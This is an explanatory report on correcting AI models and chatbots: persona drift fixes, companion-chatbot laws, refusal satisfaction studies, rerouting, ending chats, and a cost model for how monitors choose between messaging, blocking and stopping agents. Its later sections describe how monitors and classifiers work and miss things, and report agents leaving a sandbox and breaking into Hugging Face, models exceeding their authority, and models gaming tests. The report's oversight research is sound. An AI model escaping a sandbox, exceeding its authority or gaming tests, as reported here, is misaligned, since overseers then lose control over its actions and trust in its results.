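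| Who can apply it? | Anyone who can add text to the context | Whoever controls how the model generates text | Whoever can change the model's activations |

When CARE corrects a model, the user doesn't see the deleted draft. But the self-criticism fills the same buffer that the software later displays, so the user would apparently read an answer that breaks off into an apology, even though Hu and colleagues describe the corrections as invisible to the user. This could be confusing, but it at least shows that something has changed. Capping gives no such sign, so a user who found a capped model distant couldn't tell why.

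Legitimate role-play and grief are hard cases because they resemble the conversations that go wrong. Suppose a widower asks an assistant to write a letter in the voice of his late wife. Nothing about his request is unhealthy, but he is disclosing something painful and asking for a specific voice, and both kinds of message moved Lu's models away from their usual character.

A reminder might lead the assistant to interrupt the letter with concern about his mental health, but the assistant could also recognise that the reminder was irrelevant and write the letter. Its freedom to ignore the reminder is an advantage here. CARE would intervene only if its guard flagged the letter by mistake, but that could hurt him. CARE's self-criticism prompt refers to "a user's harmful request", so the assistant might apologise as if his grief were the problem.

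Capping would probably affect the letter most consistently, since it acts on any departure from the usual character, whether towards the angel or the demon. It doesn't rule out role-play. The capped Qwen still took the part of the information broker but refused to do the broker's illegal work, and the capped models still offered emotional support. But the letter might sound more like an assistant than like his wife. The emotional-intelligence benchmark can't settle this, because it has only 171 problems and doesn't measure whether a bereaved person finds a reply cold. A better test would run grief conversations and fiction-writing sessions with and without each correction and have people compare the results blind.

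For most companies, the choice depends on what they can change. A company that pays to use Claude can't adjust its activations, but it can write its own reminders. Since Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic has let developers send Claude system messages mid-conversation. A newer test feature lets a message apply to a single turn, so reminders don't pile up in the context. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can use any of the three methods.

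The company that makes a model could also combine these methods. Lu and colleagues suggest using the model's position on the Assistant Axis as a live measure of drift. The company could use that measure to decide when to send a reminder, so the novelist on chapter twelve wouldn't get one if the work had stayed within the normal range. The widower still would, because the axis measures distance from the model's usual character, not harm. The company would therefore need a second check, of the conversation itself, before sending the reminder. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

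## What do users lose when a conversation is interrupted, rerouted or ended?

Users may not notice a correction to the model, but a break reminder, a refusal, a change of model or a closed chat directly affects them. The best-measured harm is dissatisfaction with refusals. In an experiment with 480 people, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by about three and a half points on a seven-point scale, and a vague partial answer lowered it by less than half as much. Claims of more serious harm, such as abandoning someone in a crisis or driving them to a less careful service, rest mostly on argument rather than data. So does the claim that lonely users suffer when a notice reminds them that they are talking to a machine, though New York, California and China now require such notices.

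### Reminders that the law requires

All three laws are about companion chatbots, which keep up a continuing relationship with the user as a friend, partner or confidant. They differ in who must see a reminder and how often:

| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | All users, at the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | Anyone who could reasonably mistake it for a person; known minors, at least every three hours | All users, with a prominent repeat if they show signs of dependence |
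| Reminder about time spent | None | Known minors, at least every three hours | All users, after every two hours of continuous use |
| Response to suicidal thoughts | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |

New York's interval comes from the statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). California's comes from the final text of SB 243, in LegiScan's *CA SB243*. For China, the law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所) published a full Japanese translation of the rules, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Chinese rules exclude customer service, work assistants and similar tools, as long as they involve no continuing emotional interaction.

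Summaries of the Chinese rules disagree on who must receive the two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes it as required only for users who show signs of dependence. However, the translated text has a separate sentence covering continuous use by any user, and Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* also describes the reminder as applying regardless of age.

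Reminders at fixed intervals can miss heavy users. Someone who talks to an AI companion for 90 minutes four times a day spends six hours with it but never reaches two hours in one sitting. In New York, this person might see one notice a day. The Chinese rules don't define how long a pause has to be before use stops being continuous, but they require a warning whenever the provider notices excessive dependence. That duty could cover this person if the provider looks at total use.

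The penalties differ too. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation. The largest fine under the Chinese rules is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. An operator in New York could owe that much after two days. But Chinese authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would cost a large company far more than the fine.

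### Do reminders help or hurt?

In a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University and Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee dispute the idea that telling people a chatbot is not human will make them less attached to it, which is the argument for telling them. The Independent quotes Laestadius as saying that the evidence "does not currently support this idea". People may confide in a chatbot because they know it is a machine that won't judge them or tell their classmates, and confiding in it makes them more attached.

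If so, a reminder could have the opposite of its intended effect. According to WUWM, the two researchers argue that it may encourage people to disclose intimate things, although a chatbot conversation lacks the legal protection of one with a doctor or lawyer. They also worry that someone who turned to a companion out of loneliness may feel lonelier when reminded that it isn't a person. In the most extreme case, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the reminder might prompt thoughts of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. A young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message.

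This message shows that the wish can occur, but not that a reminder caused it. The commentary gives a reason to test reminders but doesn't estimate how often they do harm. Its authors call for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and what wording works best (MSUToday, 2026).

There is also little direct evidence that spending less time with a chatbot would help. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and over 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, but their loneliness may have led them to use it more. The experiment also didn't test break reminders.

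A break reminder and a notice that the chatbot is not human could have different effects. Users may lose track of how long they have been talking, but they usually know that they are talking to a chatbot. A widower who asks for a letter in his late wife's voice knows a chatbot is writing it, and a notice in the middle of the letter could hurt him without correcting any mistake. California requires both messages for known minors, so simply comparing use before and after the law could not show which of them had an effect. A randomised trial could separate their effects by giving some users only the reminder, some only the notice and some neither, and measuring distress as well as hours of use.

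### What happens when a user is in danger

New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companion services to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to help such as the 988 crisis line. California also requires a referral, and operators must publish their procedure. From July 2027, California operators must also report the number of referrals each year, according to Bass, Berry & Sims. These reports won't show whether anyone called the crisis line, or whether the referral ended a conversation in which the person was starting to confide.

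China's rules set two levels of response. If a user shows extreme mood swings, the service must produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If there are clear signs of self-harm, suicide or another threat to life, it must intervene with help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The second level also applies to users who have suffered or are about to suffer a serious financial loss. Providers must collect those contact details at registration.

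A call to a relative could save someone who would never have called a crisis line, but it also takes away the confidentiality that may have led them to speak. If Campos-Castillo and Laestadius are right about why people confide in chatbots, some users will say less once they know the service may contact their family. The emergency contact could also be the person they are afraid of. These harms are plausible but supported only by argument, and both they and the benefit of contacting a relative would need to be measured.

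OpenAI has a similar arrangement for teenagers. Just Security reports that in cases of acute distress, the company's systems and trained reviewers may notify linked parents or guardians, and in rare cases the police.

### How people react to a refusal

The experimental evidence on refusals is better than the evidence on reminders. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States and gave each of them eight questions to put to a chatbot, with a role to play for each question. A participant who asked about experiments with household chemicals might play a science teacher planning lessons, or someone hoping to create dangerous reactions at home. For each participant, the chatbot either answered the four harmless requests in full and refused the four malicious ones, or did the reverse. Participants rated its prepared replies from 1 to 7.

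The chatbot refused in four ways. A flat refusal gave no reason, while an explanation did. A redirection declined the request and offered related, safer information. A partial answer gave general information without usable details and never mentioned that it was holding anything back. The table shows how the average ratings changed compared with a full answer:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Perceived transparency | Frustration |
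|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explanation | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial answer | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

A full answer scored 5.5 for satisfaction, a partial answer about 4.1 and a flat refusal about 2.1. Explaining the refusal raised perceived transparency by 1.5 points but satisfaction by only 0.8. Explanations helped the agents in the ToolSafe experiment much more, probably because an agent can use the reason to finish the rest of its task, while a person who wanted one piece of information still doesn't have it.

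False positives affect people with harmless requests, so their reactions matter most here. The published regression implies that satisfaction in the harmless roles was 3.9 points lower after a flat refusal than after a full answer, compared with about three points lower in the malicious roles. After a partial answer, satisfaction was 1.6 points lower in the harmless roles and 1.3 points lower in the malicious ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that people in malicious roles reacted more negatively to being refused. They base this on the interaction terms in their model, but a separate term for refusing the wrong requests also affects the comparison, and adding all the relevant terms reverses their result.

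The experiment is a limited guide to what real users lose. Participants read one prepared reply to a question they didn't need answered, and their willingness to use a chatbot again was a stated intention, not observed behavior. Someone who depends on a service for work may be far angrier about a refusal but stay because switching is inconvenient. The researchers also screened all the replies for harmful content, so the study doesn't show that a model could write partial answers to more dangerous questions without revealing too much.

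### Passing the conversation to another model

A company can also switch a conversation to a different model. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different one. The company said reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently.

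Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following, noticed that some replies came from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users objected that they were paying for a choice of model, that ChatGPT hadn't told them when it overrode that choice, and that ordinary emotional remarks could trigger the switch.

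In October, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to an updated version of GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster than a reasoning model. In February 2026, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so users who preferred that model could no longer use it for any conversation.

We can't tell from the complaints how often the switch was unnecessary, but even a good classifier is likely to reroute many people who don't need it, because acute danger is rare. Suppose that 15 in every 10,000 users are in acute danger, and that the system detects all of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would then reroute about 115 people, of whom about 100 would not be in danger.

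How much this matters depends on what those 100 people lose. The new model can read the earlier conversation, so they don't have to start again, and a user who asked for help with a sad poem may still get a good one. But if the tone changes just after someone discloses something painful, they may think they said something wrong. A fair test would measure this harm as well as the benefit to the 15 people in danger.

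Rerouting could also replace some refusals of dangerous technical requests. If a classifier flags a chemistry question, a less capable model could answer it within its own limits. A student with a harmless question would still get help, but a researcher would lose more because the difference between the two models matters most on hard problems. A worse answer can also leave the user worse off than a refusal if they rely on it without knowing that a weaker model wrote it.

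### Ending a chat

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. The company intended it for rare, extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, such as repeated requests for sexual content involving children. Claude was to end a chat only after several attempts to redirect it had failed, or when the user asked it to. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case such conversations harm the model, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they do.

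Users can't send further messages in a chat that Claude has ended, but they can immediately start a new one, continue their other chats, or edit an earlier message in the ended chat and continue from there. The feature is therefore a weak barrier against a determined user, but users also lose little if Claude ends a chat by mistake. For example, a novelist whose violent scene led Claude to end the chat could return to the message before the scene and keep most of the shared work.

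Anthropic instructed Claude not to end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Ending it could leave that person with nobody to talk to, and they might take it as a rejection. This instruction helps only if Claude recognises the risk, which may be hard when a person in crisis is also abusive. The crisis provisions in New York, California and Chinese law similarly call for referral or intervention, and none calls for ending the conversation.

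China's rules also protect the user's ability to leave. When a user asks to exit, by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. A companion that answered every goodbye with another personal question would probably break this rule.

### When a companion disappears

A user whose chat has ended can open another, but this doesn't help if the company has withdrawn the character they were talking to. On 15 July 2026, the day China's rules took effect, the country's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down the personas that users had built, after ten days' notice. Tencent's Yuanbao had already closed its personas on 30 June.

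Just Security describes users mourning personas they had trained for years to sound like dead relatives or partners. Others were angry about losing a companion they had come to see as a lover. Some parents were relieved because their small children had been using AI companions heavily. These accounts come from social media, so they can't show how common each reaction was.

The rules didn't ban such personas for adults. They forbid providers from catering to users so excessively that users become dependent or their real relationships suffer, and companies must work out where that begins. Removing the whole feature was the easiest way to avoid trouble with the regulator, but it treated every user as a risk and removed harmless personas along with harmful ones. ByteDance, which makes Doubao, pointed its users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app.

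The translation by シティユーワ法律事務所 includes two rules that reduce such a loss. Providers must announce a closure in advance where they can and let users copy their chat records. But there is no minimum notice period, and the persona can't reply through a copied record. A company could reduce the loss further by letting users export the persona's instructions, though these might work differently with another model.

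Smaller apps kept running after the big ones closed their personas, and Just Security warns that users may move to these smaller apps. If the smaller apps have weaker safeguards, an intervention meant to reduce dependence could leave the most attached users less protected. The article gives no figures on how many users have moved. Researchers would have to follow individual users across services to find out, because new customers could also increase downloads of small apps.

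### Which costs have been measured

| Cost | Where it arises | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfaction and frustration | Refusals | Measured, in role-play with single replies |
| Lost work | Closed chats and changes of model | Argued; it depends on what the user can recover |
| Lost trust | Hidden changes of model | Public complaints, with no measured rate |
| Distress or loneliness | Notices that the chatbot is not human | Argued from other research on attachment |
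| Grief over a lost companion | Withdrawn personas | Users' own accounts |
| Abandonment in a crisis | Refusals and closed chats | Argued |
| Moves to less guarded services | Any intervention | Stated willingness to return; actual moves only argued |

The harms that have been measured aren't necessarily the most important. Cutting off a person in danger is far worse than three points of dissatisfaction on a survey. Rare harms are also the hardest to study, because researchers can't withhold help from people in crisis as an experiment. They could instead compare two forms of help, such as a referral shown beside the conversation and one that replaces the chatbot's answer, and count how many people contact the crisis service and how many stop writing.

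### Should the user know?

A silent intervention avoids some of these problems. It doesn't interrupt a painful conversation with a notice, and it gives less information to someone testing the limits. Partial answers, the most popular kind of refusal in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, were silent by design. Participants rated them about as transparent (4.4 points) as refusals with an explanation (4.3). They could judge only how open a reply appeared, because they weren't told what it had left out.

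Disclosing that an answer has been restricted gives users a chance to correct a false positive or work around it. If the science teacher in that experiment asks for safe experiments and gets only a vague paragraph about chemical reactions, she may conclude that the chatbot has no more information, or that no further precautions are necessary. If the chatbot discloses that it left out quantities and procedures, she can explain her purpose or consult a textbook.

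How users find out also matters. People who discovered OpenAI's rerouting for themselves objected to the secrecy as well as the new model, much like those who came across Claude's hidden reminders in its displayed reasoning. The two complaints are hard to separate, but a company can avoid the one about secrecy by using a small label next to the reply to show that a different model answered. The label need not include what triggered the switch, so it would give little help to someone trying to evade the system.

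The companion laws leave companies to decide most of what users are told about an intervention. China's rules require services to make clear that the user is talking to AI, but not that a different model has taken over or that an answer is incomplete. California requires services to publish their crisis procedure, so users can at least learn the general rule beforehand. This is especially important if a service may contact a relative, because after the call the user can no longer decide what to keep private.

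Telling users what a partial answer omits may preserve much of its benefit. The closest responses in the experiment were redirections, in which the model openly declined and offered something else, but these scored well below partial answers. That could be because people dislike an explicit refusal, or because the alternative information was less relevant to their question. Giving people the same partial answer with and without a sentence about what it omits would separate the two explanations.

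## How should a monitor choose between the responses?

A monitor usually can't determine whether the behaviour it has flagged is harmful, so any response could be a mistake. A message that barely disrupts the work can be worth sending even when the chance of serious harm is well below 1%. Stopping the model requires much stronger evidence, and how much stronger depends on the possible damage and on how likely the model is to act on a message. In one company's review of its own flags, more than nine in ten were for authorised work, so stopping at the first flag is a poor general rule.

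### Two thresholds

Let *q* be the chance that the flagged behaviour is harmful, and *H* the cost of the harm if nobody intervenes. A message costs *m* and prevents a share *e* of the harm. A stop costs *S*, and we assume for now that it prevents all of the harm. The costs can be in any unit, such as dollars or minutes of a developer's time.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | *qH* |
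| Message | *m* + *q*(1 − *e*)*H* |
| Stop | *S* |

Comparing the first two rows shows that a message beats doing nothing when

*q* > *m* / (*eH*)

and comparing the last two shows that a stop beats a message when

*q* > (*S* − *m*) / ((1 − *e*)*H*)

If *H* = 1,000, *S* = 50, *m* = 2 and *e* = 0.6, the monitor should send a message once the chance of harm exceeds 0.33%, and stop the session once it exceeds 12%.

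| Situation | Send a message above | Stop above |
|---|---|---|
| *H* = 1,000, *e* = 0.6 | 0.33% | 12% |
| *H* = 10,000, *e* = 0.6 | 0.033% | 1.2% |
| *H* = 1,000, *e* = 0.1 | 2% | 5.3% |

If the damage would be ten times greater, both thresholds are ten times lower. If the model rarely responds to messages, the range of *q* where a message is the best choice shrinks, because the threshold for sending one rises and the threshold for stopping falls. That range exists only if *m* < *eS*. If *m* is larger, the monitor should go straight from doing nothing to stopping once *q* > *S*/*H*, which is 5% when *H* is 1,000.

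The cost *m* has to include the disruption of healthy runs, and the few extra tokens are only a small part of it. If a message makes 5% of healthy runs fail and each run is worth 40 units, the disruption alone adds 2 units to *m*.

A benchmark of household robots helps show what belongs in *S*. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, gave a simulated robot 300 harmless tasks, with and without guardrails (programs that check its instructions, plans or actions). The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how many tasks the robot would have completed if every false alarm had made it fail the task.

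| Guardrail | Harmless tasks interrupted | Tasks completed | Expected if each interruption lost the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.8% | – |
| AgentSpec | 3.4% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama Guard, checking plans with images | 11.7% | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| Llama Guard, checking plans as text | 21.7% | 53.0% | 50.7% |
| EMBGuard, checking plans as text | 31.1% | 45.8% | 44.6% |
| RoboSafe | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

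The two right-hand columns nearly match, so a false alarm usually stopped the task from finishing. The value of the work the session would have finished is therefore a reasonable first estimate of *S*. RoboSafe did somewhat better than the calculation predicts, perhaps because it can have the robot replan after an interruption, but it also made harmless tasks take 4.45 times as long. AgentSpec, which uses only fixed rules, made them take 3% longer.

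The same reasoning works for any pair of responses. If response B costs more than response A but prevents more harm, B is better when

*q* > (cost of B − cost of A) / ((share prevented by B − share prevented by A) × *H*)

Suppose that blocking one action and explaining why causes a loss of 5 units and prevents 90% of the harm, because the agent has a 10% chance of finding another way to do it. If *H* is 1,000 again, a block is better than a message at probabilities above 1%, and a stop is better than a block only above 45%. A monitor that can block single actions should therefore need to stop whole sessions much less often.

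### How likely is it that a flag is right?

The thresholds are useful only to someone who knows *q*, and people tend to overestimate it. Imagine that one session in 1,000 is harmful. A monitor detects 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and a second, independent check then examines everything flagged. It detects 90% of the harmful sessions it sees and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 sessions, the results would be:

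| Sessions | Harmful | Harmless | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Flagged by the monitor and the second check | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Flagged by the monitor, cleared by the second check | 9 | 949 | 0.9% |

A monitor that correctly clears 99% of harmless sessions still produces eleven false alarms for every real one, because harmless sessions are so common. A flagged session therefore has about an 8% chance of being harmful, which, with the original loss values, warrants a message but not a stop. If a second check also flags the session, the chance rises to 62%, which clearly warrants a stop. Sessions that the second check clears still have a 0.9% chance of being harmful, which is enough for a message.

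Sending a message in all 1,089 flagged sessions would result in a loss of about 35 units per session, mostly from harm that the messages did not prevent. Stopping the 131 sessions flagged twice and sending a message in the others would reduce the loss to about 11 units per session. The second check is therefore worth having if it adds less than 24 units of loss per flagged session.

This depends heavily on the two checks making independent errors. If both react to the same superficial features, such as the word "password" in a command, the second might confirm half of the monitor's false alarms instead of 5%. An action flagged by both would then have only a 14% chance of being harmful, which is barely enough to justify stopping it.

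Real figures are similar to the 8% in the example. Snowflake, a data storage and analysis company, built a detector that reads whole sessions and looks mainly for users who direct an agent towards a cyberattack or other unauthorised work. Its reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from the company's own data. They confirmed 21, listed two more as candidates and marked 26 as needing more context. The other 561 were authorised engineering and security work, such as troubleshooting or checking permissions, which involves many of the same steps as an attack.

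Between 3.4% and 8.0% of the flags were therefore right, depending on how the 28 open cases are resolved. With the costs used here, the monitor should send a message. Snowflake warns against reading the results as the detector's accuracy in production, and the review covered only flagged sessions, so it did not measure how many harmful ones the detector missed. The reviewers also found that the agent's technique and the model's confidence were poor substitutes for context. Reviewers needed to know who had started the activity, whether it stayed within what that person was authorised to do, and whether it had any real effect.

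Long sessions make the problem worse. If the errors of Auto mode's classifier were independent, it would wrongly flag something in 55% of harmless 200-action sessions. Even if it caught every harmful session, a flag would raise the chance that a session was harmful only from 0.1% to 0.18%. Stopping every flagged session would lose about 28 units per session to prevent harm that averages one unit. Blocking only the flagged actions would lose about four units per session, at five units a block, so even blocking is worthwhile only if a retry loses less or the classifier checks only actions that could do serious damage.

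### Why the cause of the trouble matters

A message relies on the model's own judgement, which is already in doubt, so how much harm it prevents depends on what went wrong. The values of *e* below are illustrative, and the ranges use the earlier costs, with *H* = 1,000.

| Cause | Assumed *e* | Chance of harm at which a message is best |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 0.8 | 0.25% to 24% |
| Drift | 0.6 | 0.33% to 12% |
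| Prompt injection | 0.4 | 0.5% to 8% |
| Malicious user | 0.1 | 2% to 5.3% |
| Model knowingly exceeding its authority | 0 | None; stop above 5% |

A message can correct an honest mistake, because the agent is already trying to do the task and lacks a fact that the message can supply. Drift is harder to correct because the context that caused it remains, and agents that follow a message at first gradually stop. A model that has read planted instructions has to judge whether the monitor or the attacker speaks for the user. It may judge correctly, especially if the message identifies the planted text, but removing that text from the context is safer than sending a message to contradict it.

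If the user is malicious, a message from the monitor may persuade the model to refuse, but the user can rephrase the request or try again. Stopping the session doesn't prevent all of the harm, because the user can open another one. Restricting the account may be the effective response, but that decision belongs to the company, not to a program watching a single conversation.

If a model has identified that it lacks permission and continues anyway, reminding it of the rules doesn't help. The monitor has to intervene in a way that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

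The monitor usually has to infer the cause from the source of the instruction and from what the agent does after a refusal. The agent's explanation is much weaker evidence, because an honest agent and a dishonest one could give the same explanation.

Developers should estimate *e* from live sessions where possible, because it can differ in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models prone to "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so a test can help to show which of two models is more responsive.

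Before anyone has measured how a new model responds, it makes sense to rely on limits that work even if it doesn't comply. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar progression, with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start using a model internally.

### Damage that can be undone, and damage that comes too soon

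*H* should include only the damage that remains after a reasonable repair. In the running example, the coding agent's stray edits might take 20 units of work to reverse. A message is then worth sending only if the chance that the edits are wrong exceeds 17%. The threshold for a stop would be 600%, which no probability can reach, so the edits alone never justify one. The database command could destroy data worth 10,000 units or more, so even a 2% chance of harm would justify a stop.

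A threshold above 100% can also mean that stopping is dangerous. Ending a conversation with someone in crisis, or halting a database migration partway through, may do as much harm as the behaviour that triggered the flag. In these cases we can't assume that a stop prevents all the harm, and the better choice is a response that keeps the person or the data safe while the session continues.

Speed can rule out a response that would otherwise be the cheapest. A message that arrives after the database command has run prevents nothing, so its *e* is zero however cooperative the agent is. The monitor has to compare the time it needs with the time until the damage:

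- If the damage could happen in the next action, the software has to hold that action until a check is complete.
- If it would take minutes, the monitor can pause the session while a second model or a person reviews it.
- If it would build up over hours, as with slow drift, the agent can keep working during the review.

A pause allows time for a second check without committing anyone to a stop. In the base-rate example, that check reduced losses by 24 units per flagged session, so pausing every flagged session during the check is worthwhile if the pause and the check together add less than that. If reviews take hours, the pause may be nearly as disruptive as a stop.

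### How NEXUS chooses

Some monitors already choose between several responses by explicit rules. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, describe one that checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. It applies nine fixed rules on matters such as permissions, irreversible actions and budgets, and it searches the details of each step for passwords and sensitive file paths. Each violation has a severity. A small statistical model also gives the whole plan a risk score between 0 and 1. NEXUS then goes down this list and uses the first line that applies:

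| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical violations | Block |
| One critical violation, risk score 0.75 or higher | Block |
| One critical violation, lower risk score | Ask the user |
| Any high-severity violation | Ask the user |
| Any medium-severity violation | Ask the agent to revise the plan |
| None of these, but a risk score of 0.70 or higher | Ask the user |
| Anything else | Allow |

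Hossain and colleagues assign a cost to each response: 0 for allowing a plan, 0.1 for a revision, 0.3 for asking the user and 1 for a block. Their formula adds penalties for allowing an unsafe plan and for interrupting a safe one. But it treats an unsafe plan as caught whichever of the three interventions NEXUS chooses, which amounts to setting *e* = 1 for all of them. If that were true, asking for a revision would always be better than blocking, because its cost is lower. The formula therefore can't justify a block, so that decision has to come from the severity rules. Choosing by cost also requires an estimate of how much harm each response prevents.

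On 128 plans that the researchers generated from templates, NEXUS chose the intended response 64.1% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the rules without the risk score. The entire gain came from 35 plans where the score changed "ask the user" to "block", and the score caught no additional unsafe plans.

A harder test used 200 plans written without the rules' vocabulary. NEXUS never requested a revision, although that was the intended response for 40 of the plans. It sent 25 of those to the user and allowed the other 15. It also sent the user 35 of the 71 plans it should have blocked and 13 of the 35 it should have allowed. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 43.5%, but its published counts work out to 48.5%.

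By those counts, NEXUS would have sent 121 of the 200 plans to a person. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary use, but asking the user whenever the monitor's confidence is low is a poor default when people approve most prompts without much thought. On the same plans, GPT-4o chose the intended response in 55.5% of cases and also did poorly at distinguishing revisions from confirmations. Recognising that something is wrong seems considerably easier than choosing what to do about it. GPT-4o was also much slower, taking about 1.2 seconds per plan, while NEXUS took a fifth of a millisecond.

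### How OpenAI spends more effort on fewer cases

NEXUS makes each decision in one step. OpenAI's internal monitoring gathers more evidence before a person becomes involved, much like the second check in the base-rate example. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the work into four layers, which NDTV Profit describes in detail:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to miss as little as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
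2. A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read earlier parts of the session and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, another investigation compares the session with outside evidence such as network logs, then decides whether to alert a person.

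The company skips the small classifiers for the most advanced training runs and its own use of Codex, its coding agent. In these cases, the model that reads the session reviews it at the end of every turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work.

OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the small classifiers did not flag to the next layer, which makes it possible to estimate what they miss. If reviewers found three harmful sessions in that sample, about 60 had probably got past the classifiers. Snowflake's review had no such sample, so it could not estimate missed cases.

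High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. The response is milder for customers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, but it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers. This respects privacy and works well if the agent is at fault, but it also leaves the decision to the user when the user is the problem.

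These arrangements are recent. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) described an earlier monitor that read sessions only after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people.

OpenAI tested the newer system on a recording of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in. That would have left enough time for several layers of slow review. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article, notes that the company ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check. It also reports that the incident began in tests where OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, so the original failure was a gap in coverage.

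Detection worked in the September incident, even though the automatic stop failed. The monitor flagged the agent's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

### People disagree about when to interrupt

An approach that may be simpler is to ask experts when they would step in and build a monitor that imitates them. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tried this with a coding agent's attempt to fix a fault in an astronomy program. Three people given identical instructions read the same 56 actions and marked where the agent should pause, reconsider its approach or say what was unclear.

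The three people marked eight, six and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. Their agreement on where to intervene was 0.047, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best-matched pair reached 0.349 on a similar scale, and another pair did worse than chance. Even when two people chose the same action, they often wanted different interventions. One of the three first marked 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again after Modgil clarified that interventions should be rare.

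This was a single run with three readers, so the true level of agreement could be quite different. The agent eventually fixed the fault, so it's also debatable whether anyone needed to interrupt it. People would probably agree more about an agent about to delete a database than about one merely struggling.

Language models were no more consistent. GPT-5.4-mini never recommended an intervention. Claude recommended six times in one run that the agent reconsider its approach, and 13 times in another run with identical settings.

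A monitor trained to imitate one person's interruptions may learn little more than that person's habits. A better way to judge an interruption is to compare the results of matched runs with and without it. Where that is impossible, several reviewers can label the same sessions, and their disagreement can count as uncertainty about *q*. If two of five reviewers think an action is harmful, that is a reason to seek more evidence, but a majority vote would label the action not harmful.

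### Running the monitor silently first

Before a monitor intervenes in real work, its developers can run it in shadow mode, where it reads live sessions and records what it would have done but takes no action. Snowflake similarly reviewed its 610 sessions before letting the detector block anything in production.

Shadow running gives a direct estimate of *q* for each kind of flag. Reviewers should group the flags by kind, because a single average can hide large differences. An alert about reading a password file might be right 2% of the time and an alert about sending that file to an unknown server 60% of the time, so the monitor should respond to them differently.

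A reliable choice also requires enough reviewed flags. If eight of 100 are harmful, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, which includes the 12% threshold for a stop. If 49 of 610 are harmful, the range is about 6% to 10.5%, which is below the threshold, so a message is clearly better at the assumed costs. To find what the monitor misses, reviewers also need to check a random sample of unflagged sessions.

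Running the monitor silently can't show how agents would react to a message or a block, so developers have to estimate *m* and *e* in a pilot with real interventions. It also lets harmful actions go ahead, so developers should keep blocks on the few actions that nobody could undo, such as deleting production data, and test everything else silently.

### Escalating after repeated flags

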